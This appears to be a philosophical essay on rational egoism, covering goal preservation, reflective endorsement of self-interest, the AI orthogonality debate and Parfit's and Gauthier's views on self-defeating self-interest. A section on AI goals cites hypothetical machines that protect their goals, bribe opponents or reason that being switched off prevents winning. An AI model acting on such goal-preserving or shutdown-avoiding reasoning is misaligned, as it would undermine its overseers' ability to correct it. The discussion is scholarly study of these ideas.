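An agent that uses the present-standard rule will usually keep its goals, but it doesn't follow that abandoning a goal is irrational. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that abandoning a goal breaks no requirement of "means-rationality", which is adopting suitable means to one's ends. They distinguish this from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They focus on means-rationality because the usual argument for goal preservation appeals only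 to it.

Suppose that Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She knows this, but spends the day painting and never presses the button. The next day she leaves the wall half finished. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after losing it.

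Their conclusion fits a popular view of means-end rationality. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that people must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Anna, for example, could comply by giving up on her train. If rationality forbade her to give up an end, she could comply only by taking the taxi.

Critics reply that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps that goal. She needs the goal as much as she needs the paint. Someone who wants to finish a blue wall tomorrow but throws away the only tin of blue paint tonight is irrational tonight, whatever happens in the morning.

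Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will lack the means to one's end. They answer that a goal is unlike any other means, because abandoning it never makes an agent fail at something it is still trying to do. Marian would wake up wanting a blue wall she couldn't have if she lacked the paint, but if she no longer had the goal, she would wake up with no unmet goal.

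This answer is unconvincing, because people can be irrational about means and still achieve their ends. If a neighbour turns up with more paint and finishes the wall, it was still irrational to throw the tin away. On the first day, Marian wants the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid having unmet goals. She could avoid unmet goals just as well by losing the goal as by painting the wall. The dispute is largely about whether she should judge the unfinished wall by her standard on the first day or her standard on the second.

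Southan and colleagues are right about a simpler case, however. Suppose that on the first evening Marian gives up on the blue wall and ignores the button because she no longer wants what it would help her get. She never intends the end while rejecting the means, so she is as rational as Anna would be if she decided not to catch the train. Marian would be means-end irrational if she went on intending to paint the wall while knowingly letting that intention lapse, but not if she dropped the intention altogether.

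Bostrom can accept this, since he claims only that having a goal gives an agent a reason to protect it. That reason lasts as long as the goal does. An agent that always maximises V₀ won't drop V₀ unless doing so scores well by V₀, so anyone who knows the agent's design can predict that it will usually keep its goal. But this doesn't prove that every rational agent must have that design.

Once Marian stops caring about the wall, its colour makes no difference to her, but an egoist who stops caring about his own interests still has them, at least if they consist in pleasure or in objective goods. If he cancels his dental appointment, his tooth will hurt next month even if he no longer cares about himself. He might therefore lose something by giving up egoism. He might also gain, for instance if other people treated him better, and then his own goal would give him a reason to change.

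If an egoist would be worse off for giving up egoism, defenders of the Self-interest Theory can say that giving it up was a mistake. But they would be relying on their view that his own good should be his supreme aim, and means-end reasoning doesn't establish that view. Means-end reasoning also gives him no reason to reject egoism for its own faults, because it takes his goal as given.

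## Whether self-interest survives reflection

People can step back from a goal and ask whether to keep it. A man who has long looked after his own interests might wonder whether he is content to go on living that way. If he decides he is, he has endorsed his egoism on reflection. Some philosophers think nobody who reflected properly could endorse it, and others think his answer depends only on what sort of person he already is.

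### Wanting to be moved by a want

Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of this kind of stepping back in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action, such as a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt's example was a doctor who treats drug addicts and wishes he could feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and he thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

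Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has no desires about which of its desires should move it to act. He compared two addicts who both want the drug and want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, and when he takes the drug he feels overpowered by a force other than himself. The wanton addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. He may still be very clever at getting the drug.

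An egoist could also be a wanton. A machine could work out how every option would affect its lifetime welfare, and always take the best one, without having any preference about what moved it. So an agent can have self-interest as its only terminal goal without ever having endorsed that goal.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires. If the addict's craving doesn't represent his own point of view merely because he has it, it is unclear why his desire to resist the craving should. Desires of any higher order would face the same challenge. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire and then has no need to go further. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, because he is confident that a third check would give the same result.

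The comparison with arithmetic is helpful, but it works because the sum has a correct answer however confident he is. Suppose the man who has been an egoist for forty years asks himself whether he wants his own good to be the only thing that motivates him, finds that he does, and is sure he would say the same tomorrow. His goal is then fully his own, but he has not shown that he is right to have it. Watson's alternative was that a person's values, meaning his judgements about what is worth pursuing, represent where he stands. If Watson is right, the egoist must also judge that nothing except his own good is worth pursuing for its own sake.

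### Who the agent takes itself to be

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that reflection creates a problem for people that other animals don't have. A dog that wants to chase a cat just chases it. A nurse who wants to go home mid-shift can ask whether this desire gives her a reason to leave. She needs some principle for answering, and Korsgaard thought that people find one in their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. The nurse stays because she thinks of herself as a nurse, and walking out on her patients would mean giving up part of what she values in herself.

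Being someone who pursues only her own good can apparently be an agent's practical identity. Korsgaard mentioned that an agent might think of herself as the steward of her own interests, which would make her an egoist. But this identity gives much less guidance than the nurse's. The nurse knows what to do when a patient rings the bell, whereas the steward first has to find out what her interests are. If they include being a good nurse, she may also stay on the ward, but only as long as it benefits her.

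Korsgaard thought that further reflection would take the steward beyond egoism. A person who stops being a nurse still needs some practical identity, because she is a reflective creature who needs reasons. Korsgaard inferred that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and set ends. She then argued that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If a stranger calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you have some reason to stop. In her view, reasons that come from one person's humanity are also reasons for other people, so the steward must value everyone's humanity.

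Both steps are open to doubt. People need to eat, but they don't have to value their hunger, so the steward might need reasons without valuing the fact that she needs them. She can also understand other people's reasons without sharing them. When a rival tells her why he wants a promotion, she can see why it would be good for him and keep trying to get it herself.

G. A. Cohen raised a related objection in his reply to Korsgaard, printed in the same book. He described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself for breaking it. The Mafioso's practical identity seems to bind him as firmly as the nurse's binds her. Korsgaard accepted that he has a real obligation to his code, but held that if he reflected for long enough he would see that he should give it up. That last claim depends on her argument about humanity, without which her account of reflection doesn't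 favour the nurse over the Mafioso or the steward.

### What a better-informed self would want

Perhaps people reflect badly mainly because they know too little. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. For example, a woman who fears all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose her fear after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite.

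Peter Railton used a similar idea in 1986 to define a person's good. On his account, it consists in what the person would want his actual self to want if he had complete and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. (The definition refers to what the informed Lonnie would want *for* his actual self because the two have different needs. The informed one has no use for a phrasebook, but he would want the traveller to buy one.)

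On this account, what Lonnie wants now does not determine his interests. He wants milk rather than clear fluids, and he might recover or get worse without ever changing his mind. His good still depends on his own psychology, since it is what *he* would want if he knew more. Railton thought that something could hardly be good for a person if it would not appeal to him even when he was rational and fully aware of it.

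These theories can help the egoist discover what his own interests are only if he has a rule for which informed desires count. An informed Lonnie might also want his actual self to give all his savings to famine relief. The egoist could count only what the informed Lonnie wants for the actual Lonnie's own sake, but he would then need to know what benefits the actual Lonnie, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

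The theories also give the egoist no independent reason to care only about his own good. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, criticises Brandt's reasons for caring whether our desires are rational. One is that irrational desires get in the way of other desires, as when someone wants a holiday in the Bahamas but has an irrational aversion to going outside. Another is that people feel uncomfortable knowing that their desires are irrational. Piper objects that Brandt's reasons all appeal to the agent's self-interest and comfort, and so assume that self-interested action is rational. The objection is fair to the reason about comfort but weaker against the first, because someone afraid to go outside might want to visit a sick friend rather than the Bahamas. Still, an egoist can't use Brandt's test to justify self-interest if he accepts the test only because it makes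 his life more comfortable.

### Three objections to full information

David Velleman argued in 1988 that Brandt's test doesn't have a definite result. The same facts can be presented in different ways, and people's desires respond to the presentation as well as to the facts. A smoker might lose his desire to smoke if he learned about the risk of lung cancer from a film about one patient's last month, but not if he learned about it from a table of death rates. Brandt wanted the information to be vivid, but a film about the pleasures of smoking could be vivid too, and there is no obvious rule for how much of each the smoker should watch.

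David Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An adviser comparing two lives would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. Someone who has sampled every career and city can't also know how it feels to live in an Amish community with little idea of what lies outside it. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next. If she forgets each life before starting another and then recovers all the memories at once, it is hard to say how she would react. Sobel also worried that she might see her actual self's narrow life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

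Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the adviser would have any authority over the person being advised. A timid man would have to lose much of his timidity to appreciate a mountaineer's life from the inside, and change again to appreciate a monk's. He might not recognise or admire the character of the adviser he would become, and he could reasonably ask why that adviser's wishes should determine what is good for him.

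These objections matter less for small choices. The informed Lonnie needs only one medical fact to see that he shouldn't drink milk, and neither a film nor a second lifetime would change that conclusion. Full-information theories are least helpful for choices that would change what the person cares about, such as whether to have a child. An egoist can therefore use these theories to avoid many ordinary mistakes, but not to find out which of several very different lives would be best for him.

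### Choosing how to reflect

Even if each way of improving a person's judgement had a definite result, different ways might have different results. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith considers views that define what is valuable for an agent by what some idealised version of her would care about. One could idealise her by giving her more facts, more time, more intelligence or a wider range of experiences. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect all of these to produce the same values, and doubts that any one of them has more authority than the others. He concludes that at some point the agent has to *choose* which idealised version of herself to listen to, because there is nothing left for her to discover.

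Suppose Ines has always lived for herself and wants to know whether she should continue. She would come to care about strangers for their own sake if she spent a year working in a hospice, but she would remain an egoist if she spent it alone reading every book on the subject. The hospice worker would think the reader had learned many arguments without understanding what they were about. The reader would think the hospice had changed the other's feelings without giving her any reasons. Each would recommend her own year as the better way to reflect, so Ines can't settle the question by consulting them.

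When the two agree, she has an answer. Both might want her to stop smoking and see a doctor about her back, and much of prudence may consist of advice like this. But they disagree about whether her own good should be her only ultimate goal.

Someone who thinks that Ines's present will settles everything could reply that she can pick one of the years now. That would settle who her adviser is, but the adviser's recommendation would depend on facts about Ines and the world that she doesn't yet know. She might pick the library because she expects it not to change her, and then find that it does. Picking an adviser also doesn't make the adviser a good one. If it did, she could make any life good for herself by picking an adviser who would approve of it.

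### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would question the goals its designers gave it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligent machine with a terrible goal rely on two different ideas of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to consider a task in a wider context. For instance, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

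Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. But they think a machine would need something closer to general intelligence to threaten humanity, and they ask what would then stop it from examining its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. According to the usual story, it could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could think these things but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. An egoist, likewise, can presumably wonder whether anything matters besides his own good.

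The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He grants that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that humans can, but points out that considering a claim is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, and the machine will see this. If "bad" means "reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad but not care.

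Häggström thinks that intelligence would force the machine to change its goal only if three controversial claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors challenged his argument by asking why a brilliant machine that wanted only paperclips could not realise that protecting ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until I find a worthier goal". This resembles the claim that the soldier on the grenade must have been serving his own interests, since it rules out by definition that anyone could find a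 worthier final goal and adopt it. Häggström concedes that his answer is partly circular, because it assumes that agents can have the kind of stable final goals that Lindenfors was questioning.

Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent agent could question its goals, since humans sometimes do. But this isn't enough to defeat the orthogonality thesis, because a person can question a goal for years and still keep it. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also defends a version of the thesis that says only that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal *can exist*, and makes no claim about how goals change over time. On this version, a brilliant agent could remain an egoist for life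 even if most brilliant egoists eventually gave up egoism.

There is little evidence from actual AI systems. As of 2025, Ward knew of no work that had tested whether these systems can evaluate their own aims and change themselves as a result.

### Goals that change as the agent learns

An agent's goal might also change without the agent deciding to reject it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. He asks what we would do today with a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. We could read the goal as the people who set it understood it and conclude that nobody can achieve it, or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Either way, we would be doing something they never had in mind.

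Self-interest seems more vulnerable to reflection than most goals, because people have held such different theories of selves and interests. Suppose an egoist grows up believing that he has an indivisible soul and that his good lies in its salvation. At thirty he stops believing in souls. He can still say that he pursues only his own interests, but he now has to decide what "own" and "interests" refer to, and his old goal does not determine the answer. He might conclude that he should look after his body until it dies, or, with Parfit, that he had cared all along about a kind of psychological connection that comes in degrees.

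Totschnig also claims, more boldly, that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and so would keep the goals its makers gave it only if they fitted the values it recognised. This is less convincing. By definition, an agent doesn't pursue a terminal goal for the sake of anything else, and a machine could understand that humans look for justifications without needing one itself. The claim is stronger against an egoist who believes that his goal is *justified*, since he has to be able to say why.

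It is also unclear how any agent could have a reason to revise a final goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls this Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If the goal doesn't fall short of any standard, the change is arbitrary.

Petersen's solution is that people often begin with a vague end and make it more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to prefer good cheer to money, and we could say that he wanted happiness all along and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that it is hard to distinguish finding a means to it from deciding what it is. According to Petersen, the standard in such cases is coherence, or how well the agent's possible ends fit with one another and with its beliefs. He thinks coherence is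 substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

This explains how an egoist could reason about what his interests are. Petersen thinks such reasoning would also lead many intelligent machines to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Since software is easy to duplicate, a machine would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. It would then notice that it is related to its makers as its descendants are related to it, so it should consider its makers' goals when working out its own. The makers are also connected to everyone else. Petersen believes an agent that tries to reconcile all these goals is already reasoning ethically.

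He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, excluding any machine whose goal is so simple that the machine doesn't need to learn what it means. That estimate looks high. The argument is strongest on copies, since an egoist that expects to be copied has to decide which descendants to count as itself. The step from the agent back to its makers is much weaker. A woman may learn that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still not regard running the farm as any part of her purpose. And a coherent agent can take account of other people's goals, as it must, without sharing them, just as a burglar pays close attention to when the householders plan to be away.

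### Authority over one's own good

An agent might claim final authority over what its interests are. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a version of this claim for AI systems. They begin with Rawls's account of citizens, which requires that a person be able to form, revise and pursue a conception of her own good. They argue that a machine could in principle do this even if it felt nothing, though they don't think any current system qualifies as a person.

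One objection is that nothing can be good for an agent if it leaves the agent completely cold, and everything would leave an unfeeling machine cold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this objection is appealing because we dislike paternalism. People are the authority on what is good for them, so we don't want philosophers telling them that their good lies in something they don't care about. It would therefore be perverse to use the objection to overrule a machine that can say what it values and revise its view.

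This is a good reply, but "authority" can mean two things. A hospital patient has the authority to refuse an operation, and her doctors must respect her refusal even if she is making a terrible mistake. That doesn't give her the authority of an expert who is likely to be right. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are mainly interested in what a liberal society owes its members, and the patient's kind of authority may be enough for that. An egoist who wants to know what his interests are needs the expert's kind. If his good were whatever he now took it to be, he could never discover that he had been wrong about it, and it is hard to see why he would revise his view.

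Having authority over one's own good also doesn't make that good selfish. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that people's conceptions of their own good usually include the flourishing of others, and describe an artist devoted to her work and unconcerned with her own happiness. An agent that pursued only its own good in this sense might spend its life helping strangers.

### The coherent Caligula

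Reflection can revise an egoist's goal in several ways, but it doesn't follow that every egoist who reflects properly must give the goal up. Allan Gibbard (1999) tested this kind of inference in a reply to Korsgaard by imagining a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose aim is to cause as much suffering as possible and whose attitudes are consistent. Sharon Street took up the case in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). This Caligula makes no mistakes about facts or logic and sees everything that follows from his values, yet he still wants to torture people. Street thinks that an agent's reasons ultimately depend on what the agent values, and she accepts that he would have reason to do it, though the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him.

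If one perfectly consistent agent can keep an aim like Caligula's, another can presumably keep the much milder aim of looking after himself.

One might doubt that such characters are possible, since they are easy to describe in a sentence but much harder to describe in detail. Street shows this with Hortense, who shares the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit gave his imaginary man. In Petersen's retelling, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan and try to thwart it.

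Street also describes a being that could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without any such conflict. Every Tuesday its psychology changes so that it still feels pain but is as untroubled by it as the Buddha would be. Petersen agrees that this being is coherent, but he thinks that, with these details filled in, it no longer looks very eccentric, because it is trying to avoid distress on every day of the week.

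An ordinary human egoist passes this test fairly easily. He wants his life to go well every day, including Tuesdays, so he has no reason to hire thugs against himself. An egoist about to be copied is closer to Hortense, because it may hire a lawyer today to stop its successors from getting what they will each want.

Korsgaard would say that Caligula has not reflected far enough, because he relies on the value of his own humanity whenever he acts for a reason. That reply is no stronger than her argument that he must value humanity at all. A more promising reply is that someone can reflect consistently and still be mistaken. Parfit believed that some things, such as agony, give us reasons whatever we want. If he was right, Caligula is consistent but fails to see the reasons that his victims' agony gives him.

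Whether reflection must lead an egoist to reject self-interest as his only ultimate goal therefore depends on whether there are reasons of this kind that concern other people. If there are, an egoist who reflected perfectly would recognise them, and he would be mistaken to give them no weight. Otherwise, he could keep his goal however carefully he examined it. Scrooge's ghosts gave him something close to Brandt's therapy by vividly showing him his past, present and future, and he became generous. But a colder miser could have watched the same scenes, learned that nobody would mourn him, and remained selfish.

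## Whether pursuing only one's own interests defeats itself

Even if an egoist keeps his goal after careful reflection, having that goal may cause him to fail to achieve it. Someone who tries to be happy may become less happy. An agent that cares only about its own good may have a worse life than one that also cares about other things. And self-interested agents may each do worse than they would if none of them were self-interested.

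### Trying to be happy

Sidgwick argued that a desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too dominant, and he called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Many pleasures depend on being absorbed in something else. A sportsman who keeps his mind on his own enjoyment never becomes eager enough about the game to enjoy it fully. John Stuart Mill reached a similar view after a period of depression as a young man. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote in his autobiography, "and you cease to be so." He advised people to aim at something else, such as an art or the good of mankind, and to find happiness along the way.

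Mill still thought happiness was the ultimate goal of life, and Sidgwick did not conclude that it was the wrong goal either. Sidgwick called egoistic hedonism "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible hedonist will often put his own pleasure out of his mind because he will get more of it that way. For example, a widower who takes up bridge to cheer himself up should stop asking himself between hands whether it is working.

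In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is discordant enough that listeners may not be sure whether they like it. Some people only listened, while others tried to make themselves as happy as possible, moved a slider to show how happy they felt from moment to moment, or did both. Using the slider lowered people's ratings of their own happiness, and trying to be happy lowered their reported mood. The researchers called these results preliminary and pointed out that people using the slider may just have judged more accurately how little they were enjoying themselves.

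The same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999, and later asked how the evening had gone. It disappointed 83 per cent of them. On a ten-point scale, people who had planned a big party enjoyed the evening 2.43 points less than they had expected, compared with 1.57 points for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned none. These figures measure enjoyment against expectations, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who expects a 9 and has a 6.6 evening is more disappointed than someone who expects a 5 and has a 4.1, but she has still had a better evening.

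Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, ran a better-controlled experiment with 69 young women. Some read a paragraph claiming that happier people are healthier, more successful and more popular. The others read the same paragraph with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read about happiness responded less positively than the others and were more disappointed with their own reaction, by 3.1 to 1.7 on a nine-point scale. The two groups responded about equally to the sad film. Only 35 women saw the skater, so the result needs repeating.

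In a separate survey of 59 women, Mauss and colleagues found that those who valued happiness more were less happy and less satisfied with their lives, but only if they had been under little stress. One statement on the questionnaire was that things in life matter only to the extent that they affect one's own happiness, which is roughly what a hedonistic egoist believes. But another was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which unhappy people can be expected to agree with.

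Later results are mixed. Psychologists have found that people led to value happiness feel lonelier, and that pursuing happiness makes people feel short of time. But Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon reported in *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (2013) that people who tried to feel happier while listening to an upbeat piece by Aaron Copland were in a better mood afterward than people who listened without trying. Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found that a strong motivation to pursue happiness was associated with lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia.

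Pursuing happiness probably backfires sometimes, but not always. Mauss and colleagues blame disappointment rather than the attempt itself, because the women who had read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films but were disappointed only with the happy one. They add that this problem is peculiar to goals that are themselves feelings. A student who is disappointed with her marks may still have good marks, but being disappointed with how happy she feels makes her less happy. If they are right, the paradox affects hedonists much more than other egoists, since an egoist who counts knowledge as part of his good doesn't know any less because he is disappointed by how little he knows.

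### Caring about nothing else

An egoist who never monitors his own happiness might still do badly because he has no other ultimate goals. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, calls this the paradox of self-interest. Most people will probably have richer lives, even in self-interested terms, if they care about other things enough to sometimes act against their own good. For example, Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, points out that friends and loving relationships contribute more to our well-being than almost anything else, and that people with purely self-interested motives can't have them.

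Parfit's main example in *Reasons and Persons* is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed, and she would be happier if she worked less. But she could bring herself to work less only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find writing dull, which would be even worse for her. Suppose her life would be worth 10 to her if she loved her books and took regular breaks, 8 if she loved them and overworked, and 5 if she didn't much care about them. Given her psychology, she can't have the 10, and if she were purely self-interested, she would have the 5 instead of the 8.

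In another of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight and only one other driver comes past. He promises the driver a large reward for taking him home, which he can pay only when they get there. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay once he is home. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that the promise is worthless and leaves him there for the night.

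Parfit took a third case from the economist Thomas Schelling's discussion of how to respond to armed robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being identified. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has much less reason to hurt anyone.

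Schelling's case shows that a rational person can have good reason to make himself irrational, but it is no special problem for egoists, since the robber's threats work because the man loves his children. The stranded driver's trouble does come from his selfishness, but only because he blushes when he lies. A selfish man who could lie convincingly would get home and keep his money. Kate's case is the most serious of the three for an egoist because it doesn't depend on what anyone else can see, so she can't get the benefits of loving her work by pretending to love it.

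### When everybody is self-interested

Philosophers call a theory *indirectly* self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well than they otherwise would. Kate's case suggests that the Self-interest Theory (S) is sometimes indirectly self-defeating. A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well even when they follow it successfully. This can happen with S in groups, but not for one person alone, since following S successfully means doing what is best for oneself.

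Suppose that two traders, Olga and Sam, have agreed to exchange goods by post. Each can send the goods as promised (cooperate) or send an empty box (defect). The table shows what the exchange is worth to each of them, with Olga's payoff first:

| | Sam cooperates | Sam defects |
|---|---|---|
| Olga cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Olga defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Olga and Sam are in a prisoner's dilemma. If Sam cooperates, Olga gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She therefore does better by defecting whatever he does, and the same is true of him. If both act in their own interests, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

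Larger groups have the same problem. A New York Review of Books review of Parfit's book mentions his example of an overcrowded peasant society in which each person does better by having more children, but everyone does worse if they all do. The problem can also arise among people who aren't selfish, since parents who each put their own children first can together leave all their children worse off.

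Egoists can often avoid this outcome if they expect to deal with each other again. Fullhart notes that when people face such situations repeatedly, each usually does best to start by cooperating and to punish anyone who defects. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability d of another one, and that Sam will cooperate until Olga cheats him and then defect for good. If she always cooperates, she can expect a total of 3/(1 − d). If she cheats from the start, she gets 5 once and 1 each time after that, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is better if d is above 0.5, so Olga can be entirely selfish and still send the goods, as long as she will probably deal with Sam again.

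### Constrained maximisation

This doesn't help with one-off deals. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people should handle such deals by changing their dispositions. He called someone who always does what will be best for herself a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain by cheating them, but she won't cooperate with anyone she recognises as a cheat.

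Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend, though not always. Suppose that Olga lives among constrained maximisers who always recognise one another. If she is one of them, she gets 3 from each deal. If she is a straightforward maximiser, her partner detects this with probability p. When he does, they both defect and she gets 1. When he doesn't, he cooperates and she gets 5. She can therefore expect

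1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

This is less than 3 when p is above 0.5, so she does better as a constrained maximiser if people would see through her more than half the time. She could still gain on any particular deal by sending an empty box.

If there are fewer constrained maximisers, detection has to be more reliable for Olga to benefit from being one. Suppose they make up half the population, and that they too detect a straightforward maximiser with probability p. As a constrained maximiser, Olga gets 3 when she meets another one, and when she meets a straightforward maximiser she gets 1 if she spots him and nothing if she doesn't. Her average is 1.5 + 0.5p. As a straightforward maximiser, she expects 5 − 4p from half her deals and 1 from the rest, so her average is 3 − 2p. She therefore does better as a constrained maximiser only if p is above 0.6. If only one person in ten is a constrained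 maximiser, p has to be above about 0.85.

The argument so far is that an egoist may benefit from becoming trustworthy. Gauthier went further and held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. On his view, Olga acts rationally when she sends the goods, even if she knows she could get away with not sending them.

### Bombs and coconuts

Parfit accepted that S could be indirectly self-defeating but denied that this made it false. S does not require people to think about their own interests all the time or to have no other motives. If Kate's life will go better because she loves her books, S implies that she should keep loving them. If the stranded driver can become someone who keeps his word, S implies that he should.

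In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues, against Gauthier, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who has a bomb, where neither can deceive the other. His companion keeps threatening to set off the bomb, hoping to make Parfit his slave. Parfit's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, so that there is no point in making them. Once he has done so, his companion, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for Parfit to keep the coconut and die.

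Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit therefore adds to the example that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for the man on the whole, so the revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut. But a benefit he received long ago gives him no reason to let himself be blown up minutes before he would be rescued.

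Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must benefit the agent at the time he acts on it. This resolves the coconut case, but it undermines the argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating, because others are then willing to make agreements with them. But the man from the desert may have nothing more to gain from it once the stranger has driven him home. If nobody else would find out, he would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to break his promise.

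Parfit also returns to the robbery, where the man, while the drug is working, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. But if the robber watched him take the drug and already knows this, burning the manuscripts does no good. On Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a useful disposition.

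Gauthier also argued that people will do better if they believe his view. Someone who thinks it irrational to keep a promise when doing so is against their interests may find it hard to intend to keep such a promise, and others may notice. But a belief can be useful and still be false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit observes that the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, but the reward would not make this belief true.

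Parfit's objections refute the claim that a useful disposition makes every act that comes from it rational. But keeping promises still seems more sensible than dying for a coconut, and many people would think the driver should pay the stranger even if he could avoid paying. The natural explanation is that he owes the stranger the money. A pure egoist can't give that explanation, because he doesn't think what he owes others matters in itself.

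### When self-defeat counts against a theory

Parfit's defence of S has the awkward consequence that Kate can't avoid acting irrationally. If she keeps her love of writing, she will overwork, which is irrational on S because it is worse for her than resting. Getting rid of that love would also be irrational, because her life would be worse without it. Parfit thought this was no objection to S, but *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (1996), a paper in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, argues that it is a good objection and that all of Parfit's replies are inadequate.

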